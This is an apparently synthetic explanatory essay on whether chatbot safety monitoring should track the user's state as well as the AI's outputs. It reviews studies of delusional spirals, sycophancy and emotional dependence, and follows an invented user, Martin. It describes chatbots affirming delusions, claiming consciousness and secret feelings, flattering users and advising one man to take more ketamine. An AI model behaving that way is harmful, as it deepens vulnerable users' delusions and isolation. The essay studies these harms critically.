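# Should Safety Monitoring Model the User as Well as the AI?

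## What it means to monitor the user as well as the AI

Dyadic monitoring is a form of AI chatbot safety monitoring that tracks the user's state, the model's behaviour, and how each affects the other. (A dyad is a pair.) Most chatbot safety systems have monitored only one of the two. Model-only monitoring judges the AI's outputs without estimating anything about the user.

Many people now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as companions and confidants. Clinicians have begun to describe a minority of users who drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis, and this kind of harm led to interest in monitoring the user as well as the AI. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, the King's College London researcher Morrin (2026) argues that a person can deteriorate badly while the conversation contains no overtly unsafe text. The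 damage comes through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people. A filter that checks messages one at a time for forbidden content would miss this harm.

### Classifiers and sycophancy

Both approaches rely on classifiers, models that assign a message or conversation to a category such as "possible suicidal intent". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, runs a small classifier on active conversations on its website. When the classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts, or a fictional story centred on suicide, the site shows a banner with helplines and other ways to reach a trained person.

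The kind of monitoring a classifier does depends on which text it takes in and what it looks for there. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built a model-only system that checks the chatbot's replies for eight behaviours. Four are ways of posing as human: the model claims consciousness, emotions, a body or a life history. Three concern its relationship with the user: it says that it needs the user to stay or come back, presents itself as better than human company, or promises to take the user's side whatever the evidence. The eighth is helping the user to spy on somebody else or expose that person's private information.

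To be dyadic, a system must form a user state, which is its estimate of a person's present condition, and not just read what the user writes. Many existing filters check a request before the model answers it, and *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that most safety classifiers treat harm as a property of that input. Such a check rejects a request for a bomb recipe whoever sends it, and passes a request for help with a cover letter even if the sender is in despair, because it doesn't use a user state.

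Sycophancy is the model behaviour that matters most here. Anthropic defines it as telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true or would benefit them. It probably comes from training, in which developers ask people to rate sample answers and then adjust the model towards the answers that score well. People tend to like agreement, and *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains that validation feels good to a rater in the moment, whatever its long-term effect on a user.

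Sycophancy is also hard to judge from a reply alone. "You're right, and hardly anyone notices that" can be a fair answer to a sharp observation or a bad answer to a delusion, so a monitor needs to see the user's message too. The monitor still counts as model-only if it uses that message to judge the reply without drawing conclusions about the user.

### One case, two monitors

Martin, an invented user, is a surveyor who likes popular science. For a few evenings he asks a chatbot about quantum physics and gets correct answers. By the end of the week he has a theory that if observation fixes the state of a particle, an observer must have a mind, and a chatbot that can discuss the experiment must be an observer. The chatbot calls this a profound insight. In the second week he asks whether it is awake. It replies that something stirs in it when they talk, and that it has never told anyone else.

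From then on Martin writes mostly between one and five in the morning. He mentions that he has given up his Thursday football game because his friends "talk about nothing". In the third week the chatbot's replies become ordinary again. It summarises articles for him and writes a polite excuse to his sister. On the last night he asks for help with a note giving his telescope to his nephew, since he won't need it any more. The chatbot writes a kind, well-written note.

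| Days | Model-only monitor | Dyadic monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5: physics questions | No flag | No flag; calm tone and evening use give a baseline |
| 6–9: the theory | Perhaps a flag for sycophancy, if the monitor covers it | The same flag, plus an odd belief that Martin states more firmly after each compliment |
| 10–14: "are you awake?" | Clear flags: the model claims consciousness and emotions | The same flags, plus a matching belief in Martin's own messages and a shift to night-time use |
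| 15–20: everyday help | Little or nothing | Growing dependence: the football, the excuse to his sister, the nights online |
| 21: the telescope | No flag; the text is a courteous note about a gift | Possible acute risk: he gives away a prized possession after weeks of isolation and apparent sleep loss |

The case is modelled on real ones. In *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the computer scientist Jared Moore describes users who think they have found a uniquely conscious chatbot. The article attributes these spirals to a model responding to an unusual idea with affirmation and intimate reassurance.

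The model-only monitor does well from day 10 to day 14, and it would do well outside the example too. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT built up a man's belief that the fate of the world lay in his hands. OpenAI's safety tooling repeatedly flags the chatbot's side of that transcript. If a company acted on flags like these and corrected the reply before Martin received it, the events of his third week might never happen. That is a strong argument for fixing the model and leaving the user alone.

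The difficulty starts on day 15, when the worst replies are in the past and Martin's belief no longer depends on them. If the company switched to a perfectly behaved model that morning, Martin would still hold the belief. The new model might well notice the hint about the telescope from the conversation, but it would then be estimating the user's state inside the chatbot instead of leaving that to a separate monitor.

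The right-hand column of the table, though, overstates what a monitor can observe. A monitor can't observe that Martin sleeps badly, only that he sends messages at four in the morning, as night-shift workers also do. The football is in the transcript only because he mentioned it, and if he had said less about himself, much of the column would be blank. Morrin warns that nobody can reliably infer a mental state from a transcript, because people in very different conditions can produce similar language and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

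### Acute risk, false belief and dependence

The table mixes three conditions that a dyadic monitor has to handle differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers much the same three: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania (with isolated delusions as a milder signal), and "emotional reliance", the company's term for dependence.

Acute risk means signs that a user may soon harm themselves or someone else. It can rise within an hour, so help the next morning may come too late. It is sometimes the easiest of the conditions to detect, because the person states a plan, but at other times the only signs are indirect. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that an ordinary-looking request can mean something else after earlier signs of distress, so the company now keeps short "safety summaries"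 of such signs.

A false belief usually takes days or weeks to build, and much of the process is visible because the person wants to talk about it. But the messages can be hard to interpret, since a novelist trying out a character's voice may write sentences that look just like Martin's. The label "delusion endorsement" therefore describes a message that appears to affirm an impossible or highly implausible belief, and does not diagnose whoever wrote it. The urgency depends on what the person means to do. Someone who thinks a relative is poisoning him may need a response sooner than someone who thinks a chatbot is awake, who can probably wait for a careful conversation.

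Dependence is attachment to a chatbot that harms the user's relationships, obligations or well-being. It is the slowest risk to develop and the least urgent at any given moment. It is also the hardest to detect, because most of the evidence lies outside the conversation, such as the football game that Martin missed. Heavy use alone does not establish dependence. OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment that harms other parts of the user's life. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) divides the development of dependence into five stages. The user begins with practical use, then credits the system with thoughts and feelings, then adapts his behaviour to its apparent social role, then forms an emotional attachment that affects his daily life, and finally replaces human relationships with the chatbot.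 Martin goes through all five stages in only three weeks.

A monitor for acute risk has to be able to react to a single message, but a monitor for dependence should rarely do so, because one affectionate message is weak evidence of dependence.

### The working parts

A dyadic system runs in a loop that begins with an estimate of the user's state. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes how Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, handles suicide and self-harm. A fast model flags any message that might be relevant, aiming for high recall, so that few real cases are missed. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages for precision, so that most of those left are real cases. This classifier takes in only the user's text, not the chatbot's replies. On its own, it covers one side of the conversation, and the Microsoft system covers the other.

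An estimate of the user can also cover much more than a single message. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes a written scheme for rating how far a person's capacity for full autonomy is compromised. Its examples of a stable user include someone who still gets anxious on highways three years after a car accident, and an introvert who is content with his own company. A cruder scheme could easily rate both as less stable. Rating users this way requires a good deal of judgement about their lives, much of it based on passing remarks.

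The system then has to update its estimate as the conversation goes on, following the trajectory of one or more conversations rather than a single message. Picano and Niyato treat the user's stage as hidden, so their system holds a probability for each of the five stages. At every turn, it updates these probabilities based on the type of reply the chatbot has just given, then again based on the cues in the user's next message. A reply that encourages companionship makes a further slide more likely, while a protective reply makes a step back more likely.

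Suppose the system estimates a 20 per cent chance that Martin has reached the stage of emotional attachment. If the chatbot told him it had missed him, the estimate would rise even before he replied. A cheerful message from him about Thursday's game would lower it. This makes the monitoring fully dyadic, since the chatbot's own behaviour affects the estimate of the user.

Next, the estimate has to change the reply. Conditioning means giving the model an assessment of the user before it writes. *AI Psychosis* (2026) uses a single score derived from the user's most recent message. Picano and Niyato's system chooses a type of reply from a fixed list, such as keeping a boundary or de-escalating, and leaves the wording to the language model. When Ash confirms that a user is at risk, it shows a crisis banner and checks the chatbot's output more closely for up to five turns. On day 12, the chatbot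 might instead tell Martin plainly that it is a language model with no secret to share, and ask how he has been sleeping.

The last step is referral, which means passing a concern to a person, whether a reviewer at the company, a relative, a crisis service or the police. Showing a helpline banner doesn't count as referral, because it leaves the call to the user. An error in the first estimate can carry through to every later step, and it does more harm the further it goes. A needless police visit can do a user serious harm, while a needlessly gentle reply does almost none, so a system should require far more certainty before it involves the police than before it softens its tone.

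### Four positions

People disagree about whether companies should build all of this. Some would monitor both the user and the AI. Dohnány and colleagues recommend guardrails that adjust when the system detects signs of vulnerability. Vulnerability here means anything about a person or their situation that makes a given reply more likely to harm them.

Opponents of this approach would make the model safe for everyone without profiling users. Much of the reasoning comes from Akpinar and colleagues, who argue that psychological harm depends on personal context that a monitor mostly lacks, whereas the model's behaviour is observable and is the part that developers control most directly.

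*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the chatbot respond to the situation without classifying the person. It would treat a request to confirm a suspicion with care, whoever made it, and would drop its assessment when the situation ended instead of continuing to apply it to the user.

Others would track the user only with consent. *Delusions by design?* proposes digital advance statements for people with psychotic disorders, and MindSite News' *AI Fuels Psychosis. Here's How Therapists Can Help Clients Protect Themselves* (2025) describes a plan in which therapist and client record the themes of past delusions, along with permission for the AI to step in if they return. This is advance consent, which a person gives while well to what others may do later in a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a narrower option, open to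 any adult, that lets users name someone for the company to alert. Martin, who came to ask about physics, would have had little reason to sign up for either.

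## How harm can arise from the exchange rather than from one side

Whether dyadic monitoring could have helped Martin depends partly on what made him worse. The chatbot may have talked him into a belief he would never have reached alone, or he may already have been falling ill and would have fixated on something else, such as a radio presenter, without it. Some researchers think the user and the chatbot cause the harm together, each reinforcing the other.

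### Feedback or coincidence

Dohnány and colleagues call this mutual push bidirectional belief amplification. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot, which training has made agreeable, fluently and confidently treats it as reasonable. The user takes this as a well-informed second opinion and writes the next message with more conviction. Because the chatbot composes each reply from the whole conversation so far, the firmer message makes its next reply firmer too. The paper's title uses the psychiatric term *folie à deux*, which means a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

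The loop also depends on the user's own tendencies. People give extra weight to evidence that fits what they already think, and they readily assume that a fluent partner has a mind. Dohnány and colleagues expect more trouble for people with psychosis, who often form confident beliefs on little evidence, and for isolated or socially anxious people, who have fewer friends to contradict the chatbot. A user who dislikes a sceptical reply can also start a new conversation, which is harder to do with a friend.

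To test whether such a loop could occur at all, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One played an employee whose team had gone to lunch without inviting them, and the other played a chatbot with one of six manners, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated each message for paranoia. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, the paranoia in each side's message predicted the paranoia in the other's next message, with coefficients of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot. The first coefficient is weak evidence about people, because a language model played the user and language models adapt to whatever text they get. The second is better evidence about chatbots, because a real chatbot produced those replies, although it had been told what manner to adopt. Dohnány and colleagues call much of their proposal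 speculative.

Carlbring and Andersson (2025) grant in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that a chatbot may change the risk because, unlike a radio, it replies and usually agrees. They also point out that people with psychosis have long found private messages in radio and television broadcasts, since each generation's delusions take their themes from the technology of the day. This history supports the rival explanation that these chatbot users would have deteriorated anyway and that the chatbot only echoes them.

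One patient's history contains evidence for both accounts. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with depression and anxiety but no earlier psychosis. After about 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, whether her dead brother had left an AI version of himself for her to find. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him, but it also listed traces he had left online, told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging, and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital. She recovered, but three months later, off her antipsychotic and back on a prescription stimulant, she slept badly while travelling and the same delusion returned. This relapse happened largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which by then ran a newer model that she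 found much harder to manipulate.

Pierre and colleagues accept that the chatbot's role in the woman's second episode may have been "more coincidental than causal". They conclude the opposite about the first episode, because her chat logs show the chatbot helping to form the delusion. But she had lost sleep and was taking stimulants both times, and someone who has had one delusion may need less help to have it again, so her case can't settle whether the chatbot's role was causal.

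Hospital records cover more patients in less detail. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. This leans towards the rival account. But 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned harmless AI use, so many of the "existing" symptoms may have been very recent. The raters put nobody in a separate category for delusions that patient and chatbot had built up together in dialogue. However, the study had no chat logs, and clinicians'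 notes are poor evidence of what was said in a dialogue.

The rival account, that the chatbot only echoes the user, supports monitoring users, even though it sounds like a defence of chatbots. If it is right, fixing the chatbot would spare few people, but the transcript would still contain signs that somebody was falling ill, whatever the cause. The feedback account gives more reason to fix the chatbot, because it holds that each agreeable reply does some of the damage.

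### Nineteen chat histories

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations to try to distinguish between the two accounts. Nineteen people who had gone through delusional episodes donated their chat histories, which contain 390,447 messages. Some donated through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and others through media contacts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which covers the same people, reports 4,761 conversations with a median length of 14 messages. Nine of the histories featured a new pseudoscientific theory, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and nine featured talk of AI sentience; Martin's would have featured both.

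A language model labelled 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion, though its labels were not always accurate. The chatbots' higher rate doesn't show who was influencing whom, so Mehta and colleagues built a statistical model of how the labels followed one another.

In this model every delusional message gives a push that fades. A push can travel along four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user to his own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own later messages. For each pathway the model keeps a running total, $z$, and updates it whenever the receiving side takes a turn:

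$$z_t = e^{-\lambda}\,(z_{t-1} + u_t)$$

Here $z_{t-1}$ is the total left over from the receiver's previous turn, and $u_t$ is the number of new delusional messages that have arrived through the pathway since then. Multiplying their sum by $e^{-\lambda}$ shrinks it, and a larger decay rate $\lambda$ shrinks it faster. The total is a "latent state" because nobody observes it directly. It starts at zero in every new conversation.

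Two of these totals then set the chance that a given message endorses a delusion. For a message from the user (H for human, C for chatbot):

$$\text{log-odds} = \alpha_H + \beta_{CH}\,z_{CH} + \beta_{HH}\,z_{HH}$$

The term $\alpha_H$ is the user's baseline, and each $\beta$ is the strength of a pathway. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, and adding 1 multiplies them by about 2.7. An equation of the same form covers the chatbot's messages, using the other two pathways. Baselines and strengths vary across participants around a group average, while the decay rates are the same for everyone.

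To test the rival account, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the chatbot-to-user pathway, so that a chatbot could echo its user but not influence him. The log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the labels, fell from −128,698.67 to −130,192.91. Doubling the difference gives a chi-squared statistic of 2988.49 with three degrees of freedom, one for each parameter removed (the pathway's average strength, its variation between people and its decay rate). If the pathway had no effect, chance would produce a statistic above about 16 only once in a thousand tries.

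So the echo-only model fits worse, and chance can't explain the difference. The size of the statistic is a much weaker guide to the size of the influence, because the nineteen users wrote 180,921 messages in total, and with that many, even a slight dependence produces a very large statistic. Per message, the better-fitting model gives the label that actually occurred a probability less than 1 per cent higher, on a geometric average, than the echo-only model does.

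The estimated strengths and decay rates are more informative. The table lists them for each pathway, then shows how much a single delusional message adds to the receiver's log-odds at later turns, calculated from the equation using the group averages.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | 1st turn | 2nd turn | 3rd turn | 5th turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
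| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| User to himself | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

A user's influence on the chatbot starts at 5.68 and decays at a rate of 1.51 per turn, while the chatbot's influence on the user starts at 1.25 and decays at 0.86. After $t$ turns they are $5.68e^{-1.51t}$ and $1.25e^{-0.86t}$, which are equal when $t = \ln(5.68/1.25)/(1.51-0.86)$, or about 2.3. The user therefore has the larger influence through the second turn, and the chatbot has the larger influence from the third turn on, though both effects are small by then.

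Suppose Martin opens a new conversation with a message that endorses his theory. For an average participant, that raises the chance that the chatbot's first reply endorses it from 7 per cent to 21 per cent. If he then drops the subject, the effect of his message has nearly disappeared by the third reply. But if the first reply endorsed the theory, that endorsement has a lasting effect of its own, making the chatbot more likely to endorse the theory in later replies.

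This last pathway was the strongest. Averaged over all the chatbots' messages, their own earlier endorsements added 1.09 to the log-odds of another. The corresponding averages were 0.39 for users' influence on themselves, 0.38 for chatbots' influence on users and 0.24 for users' influence on chatbots. As the table shows, a single endorsement's effect on the chatbot that made it isn't much stronger or longer-lasting than the equivalent effect for a user, so the gap must come mostly from frequency. Chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often, so they tended to make a new endorsement before the effect of the old one had faded, and the effects accumulated. On the fitted values, an unbroken run of chatbot endorsements eventually adds about 4.0 to the log-odds of the next, enough to make it roughly 80 per cent likely even if the user has changed the subject. An unbroken run of user endorsements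 adds only 1.6 to the chatbot's log-odds, because the effect of each has almost vanished before the next.

The likely reason is that a chatbot composes each reply from a text that includes its own earlier replies, and a language model tends to continue a text in the manner in which it began. The chatbot could therefore keep saying that something stirs in it because it had said so twenty minutes earlier, even if it had stopped showing Martin the sycophancy that most public discussion blames.

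The comparison is slightly biased against the chatbot, however, because the model resets every total to zero when a conversation ends. That is roughly accurate for a chatbot with no memory of past chats, but people keep their beliefs between conversations. Because these conversations are so short, much of a user's entrenchment could happen between them, and the model can capture that only as a higher baseline.

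None of this proves that the chatbots caused the delusions. Mehta and colleagues rely on temporal dependence, which economists call Granger causality: a chatbot's messages improve predictions of the user's next message beyond what his own history allows. This falls short of causation because something else may drive both sides. Martin, for example, might already be convinced and badly short of sleep when he types "go on". Those two words don't endorse anything, so they get no label. The chatbot's reply expands on the theory and gets a label, as does Martin's next message, which adds an idea of his own. The chatbot's message came first and predicted his, but he might have written the same thing after a much duller reply.

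The sample also can't show how much chatbots contribute to delusions. All nineteen people had delusional episodes and came forward for a study of chatbot harms. The sample therefore leaves out users who received the same flattery without becoming delusional, and users who became delusional even though a sceptical chatbot argued with them. Any estimate would need both groups. An experiment would settle the question, but it would be unethical to try to induce delusions.

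Developers mostly test whether a chatbot avoids a bad reply. Mehta and colleagues want them to test also whether it can recover after giving one, which would be useful even if the causal question stays open. Their results also favour a monitoring system that reads both sides of the conversation and follows it over many turns. A delusional message from the user is a useful early warning, since the chatbot is most likely to follow the user's delusion in its next reply or two. Mehta and colleagues rule out using their labels to diagnose people or trigger automatic enforcement.

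### The same chatbot with different users

If the person contributes to the loop, we would expect chatbots to behave worse with some people than with others. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Their system, SIM-VAIL, uses one language model to play a user, a second as the chatbot under test and a third to score the chatbot's replies. The paper has the same senior author as the feedback account of Dohnány and colleagues, the Oxford psychiatrist Matthew Nour, so it isn't a fully independent check.

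The simulated users had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which here means a fear of abandonment and a constant need for reassurance. Each also had one of six intents: to have the chatbot confirm a belief, to be soothed so that they could avoid something, to make the chatbot a close companion, to play down their symptoms, to get permission for or help with something risky, or to glorify their suffering. A simulated user with each of the thirty combinations talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The scores for "concerning behaviour" ran from 1 to 10.

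Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. The user's intent also mattered, and its effect varied by user. Simulated users with OCD got fairly safe replies except when they sought dependence or help with a risky plan. Scores were lower, meaning the chatbots behaved better, when psychologically healthy simulated users had the same six intents, so the requests alone don't explain the bad replies. Scores also rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis.

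The type of harm varied as well as the amount. With psychosis and mania it tended towards stigma and overt harm to others. With depression, OCD and insecure attachment it tended towards dependence, avoidance and endless reassurance. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that reducing one type of harm can worsen another, since a more empathetic chatbot might do less overt harm but encourage more dependence. One referee added in the *Peer Review File* that most untrained people would offer reassurance to someone with OCD, and that validating a patient's emotions (as distinct from their beliefs) is basic to good therapy for psychosis. A blanket rule against validation would therefore be a mistake. The audit's best argument for modelling the user's state is that a kind reply may help one person but reinforce another's compulsion, and it's impossible to tell which from the words alone.

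The differences between chatbots support fixing the chatbots instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score (lower is better), and behaved about equally well with every profile. Because Anthropic models had played the user and done the scoring, the researchers repeated the test with an OpenAI model in both roles. Claude's average rose to 1.9, still well below the 3.02 that the runner-up, GPT-5, scored in the original test. Grok 4, from xAI, did worst. All nine models are now old, but if a 2025 model could treat thirty kinds of user safely without a separate monitor to tell it who they were, then much of the variation between users comes from weaknesses that developers can fix. Claude may, however, have worked out the user's condition for itself.

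A second referee objected that the audit's rising scores might not show a loop, since they would look the same if chatbots simply got worse over a long conversation, whatever the user did. Weilnhammer and colleagues answered with two experiments on conversations in which a chatbot's reply had scored 7 or more. In one, they replaced the user message just before the bad reply with a calmer version, and the new reply was much safer. In the other, they rewrote the bad reply and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies over the next five turns scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unaltered copy, with no clear sign of the benefit fading.

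This is causal evidence that Mehta and colleagues could not collect, and it agrees with their finding that chatbots carry their own replies forward. It covers only the chatbot's half of the loop, because the user was a program instructed to provoke failures and the researchers measured the chatbot's later behaviour, not whether anybody's belief had changed. The University of Oxford cautions that such stress tests don't show how often trouble occurs in ordinary use. The 27 clinicians who rated a sample of the exchanges agreed with the automatic scores (a correlation of 0.49) slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.41). This supports the automatic scoring, but the clinicians' limited agreement with one another raises some doubt about how clear the concept is.

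SIM-VAIL changes the user and records how the replies change. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) instead held the reply fixed and changed the information the rater had about its recipient. The researchers put ordinary health and money questions modelled on Reddit posts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, with details such as income, debts, illness and social support. A rater then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with the client's profile.

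For low-vulnerability clients, the profile made little difference or raised the score slightly. For high-vulnerability clients, the score for the same answers dropped from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For example, advice to put all spare cash towards credit card debt suits a salaried worker with savings but could leave someone without savings unable to pay the rent.

To test whether users could close the gap by mentioning their circumstances, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal facts to each question. With five facts, the score for answers to high-vulnerability clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below what the same answers got from a rater who didn't see the client's profile. The results were about the same whether the facts were those that professionals thought most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to share, because the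 two lists were nearly identical.

The rater was another language model, OpenAI's o3, and Kempermann and colleagues didn't check its scores against those of human experts. Telling a rater that a client is poor, ill and alone is also likely to lower the score. The direction of the result is believable, but the two-point drop shouldn't be taken as an exact measurement.

The study partly supports monitoring users, since a safety check without information about the person overrates the advice given to those with the most to lose. But the profile held fourteen facts, and even five weren't enough to bring the answers up to standard. A monitor that reads only the conversation will often have fewer. Kempermann and colleagues conclude instead that developers should test their models against a wide range of invented profiles before release, which requires no information about any real user.

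### Spirals without a vulnerable user

Both of those studies suggest that a system should identify vulnerable people and take more care with them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows why that might not be enough. It models an ideal user who has no biases, never tires and updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and she still spirals into delusion.

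The user is deciding between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and at first thinks them equally likely. In each round, she states an opinion that leans towards the claim she currently thinks more likely. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence and reports one of them. Each piece points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. The user assumes every report is impartial.

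Each report multiplies the odds of the claim it favours by 1.5, the ratio of 3/5 to 2/5. To become 99 per cent sure of the false claim, the paper's threshold for a catastrophic spiral, she needs twelve more reports for it than against it. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, because the evidence keeps moving her back towards the truth. With a sycophantic chatbot, if early reports happen to favour the false claim, she becomes more likely to voice it. The chatbot then gives her more support for it, which makes her more likely to voice it again.

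Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when a tenth of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became certain of the false claim. They cite measured sycophancy rates of 50 to 70 per cent in leading models of the time. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage than a sycophantic one at every level, so the harm comes from the feedback between user and chatbot as well as the falsehoods.

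They then tried two remedies. Forbidding the chatbot to say anything false reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them, because a chatbot with two facts to choose from can usually find one that suits the user. The chance that at least one of the two points away from the truth is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent, against 40 per cent for a fact picked at random. The other remedy was to warn the user, who then estimated how sycophantic the chatbot was and discounted its reports to match. This cut spirals sharply, but they remained more common than with an impartial chatbot when between a tenth and a half of replies were sycophantic, since less frequent flattery is harder to detect. For a warned user, a truthful sycophant was more dangerous than a lying one, because selected facts gave the user less evidence of sycophancy.

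The paper opens with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling. By the same account, he increased his ketamine intake on the chatbot's advice. Because he was already taking a drug that can distort perception, he is a weaker example of an invulnerable user than the paper's mathematical one.

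An ideal reasoner who starts at even odds is also a strange model of delusion, since few people begin by thinking it as likely as not that the universe is false. A user who initially gives the false claim a 1 per cent chance needs 23 net reports in its favour instead of 12, and Chandra and colleagues confirm that spirals are rarer when the user starts with a stronger belief in the truth. They find that users can spiral without any special vulnerability, but vulnerability may still make a spiral more likely, as SIM-VAIL and the hospital records suggest.

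*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) also offers some evidence from real people. In its experiment, 557 online volunteers tried a number puzzle. Each saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and then received further sequences from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Of those who got random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule. Of those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which examples to choose, 5.9 per cent found it, and people in this group became more confident as they went along. The success rate was similar, at 8.4 per cent, among people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guess.

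A version told to flatter people did no worse than the ordinary chatbot (11.8 per cent found the rule), so the choice of examples probably did more harm than any praise. A five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake is very different from a delusion, but the ordinary chatbot misled volunteers who weren't selected for any vulnerability.

Both papers recommend changing how evidence is selected. A filter for false statements or gushing praise would pass every sequence in the puzzle and every reply from the truthful sycophant. The papers also count against any monitoring system that sorts users into vulnerable and robust and protects only the vulnerable, because the ideal reasoner would always be classed as robust and so go unprotected. A monitor could track her user state, the growing certainty in her own messages, but it would have to compare that with the evidence the chatbot had selected for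 her.

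## Estimating risk, false belief and dependence from what a user writes

Developers usually estimate a user's state by labelling messages. They define what counts as, say, a suicidal message, collect examples, give the definition and examples to a classifier, and compare its labels with those of people who read the same messages.

### How a label is made

Jared Moore and colleagues describe this process in detail in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They wanted to label all of the roughly 390,000 messages in the nineteen chat histories that Mehta and colleagues modelled. Five team members read samples from the histories, and three histories in full, and noted recurring themes. They refined these themes into 53 draft codes with a psychiatrist's help, drawing on clinical questionnaires and diagnostic manuals for psychosis. The team then labelled some messages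 by hand, had a language model label the same messages, and revised the codes wherever the two sets of labels disagreed. After three rounds, 28 codes remained.

Eighteen of the codes describe the chatbot's messages. They cover sycophancy, declarations of love or friendship, delusional content (including claims of sentience), and responses to talk of suicide or violence. The other ten describe the user's messages. They include endorsing a delusion, treating the chatbot as sentient, expressing romantic interest in it, feeling isolated, mentioning a psychiatric diagnosis, and having suicidal or violent thoughts.

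Much of the effort in defining these labels goes into deciding what to exclude. Fiction and jokes don't count as endorsing a delusion. Neither do beliefs that many people hold, such as astrology and the common religions, so the label depends partly on what other people believe. The code for suicidal thoughts requires an explicit statement of present or future intent, desire or plans, so Martin's note about the telescope would not qualify. One of the code's negative examples is a set of song lyrics.

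The classifier was Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model. For each code, it read a message and the three before it, wrote a reason, quoted the relevant words and gave a score from 0 to 10. Most codes applied at a score of 7 or higher, but the codes about harm required at least a 9. A higher cutoff generally improves precision and lowers recall.

### How accurate the labels are

To check the classifier, Moore and colleagues took twenty messages for each code, ten it had marked as matches and ten chosen at random. Three team members judged each message without seeing the classifier's answer, and their majority verdict became the standard. The table gives results for six of the user codes. Kappa measures how much the human raters agreed with one another beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

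| What the user's message shows | Precision | Recall | Human agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | .90 | 1.00 | .93 |
| Suicidal thoughts | .80 | 1.00 | .86 |
| Romantic interest in the chatbot | .75 | .90 | .40 |
| Endorsement of a delusion | .67 | .80 | .53 |
| Belief that the chatbot is sentient | .58 | .88 | .34 |
| Friendship with the chatbot | .42 | 1.00 | .51 |

The classifier and the human raters both did best when the user stated something outright, such as "I have no one to talk to." It is harder to tell whether "you always get me" is a joke, a courtesy or a sign of attachment.

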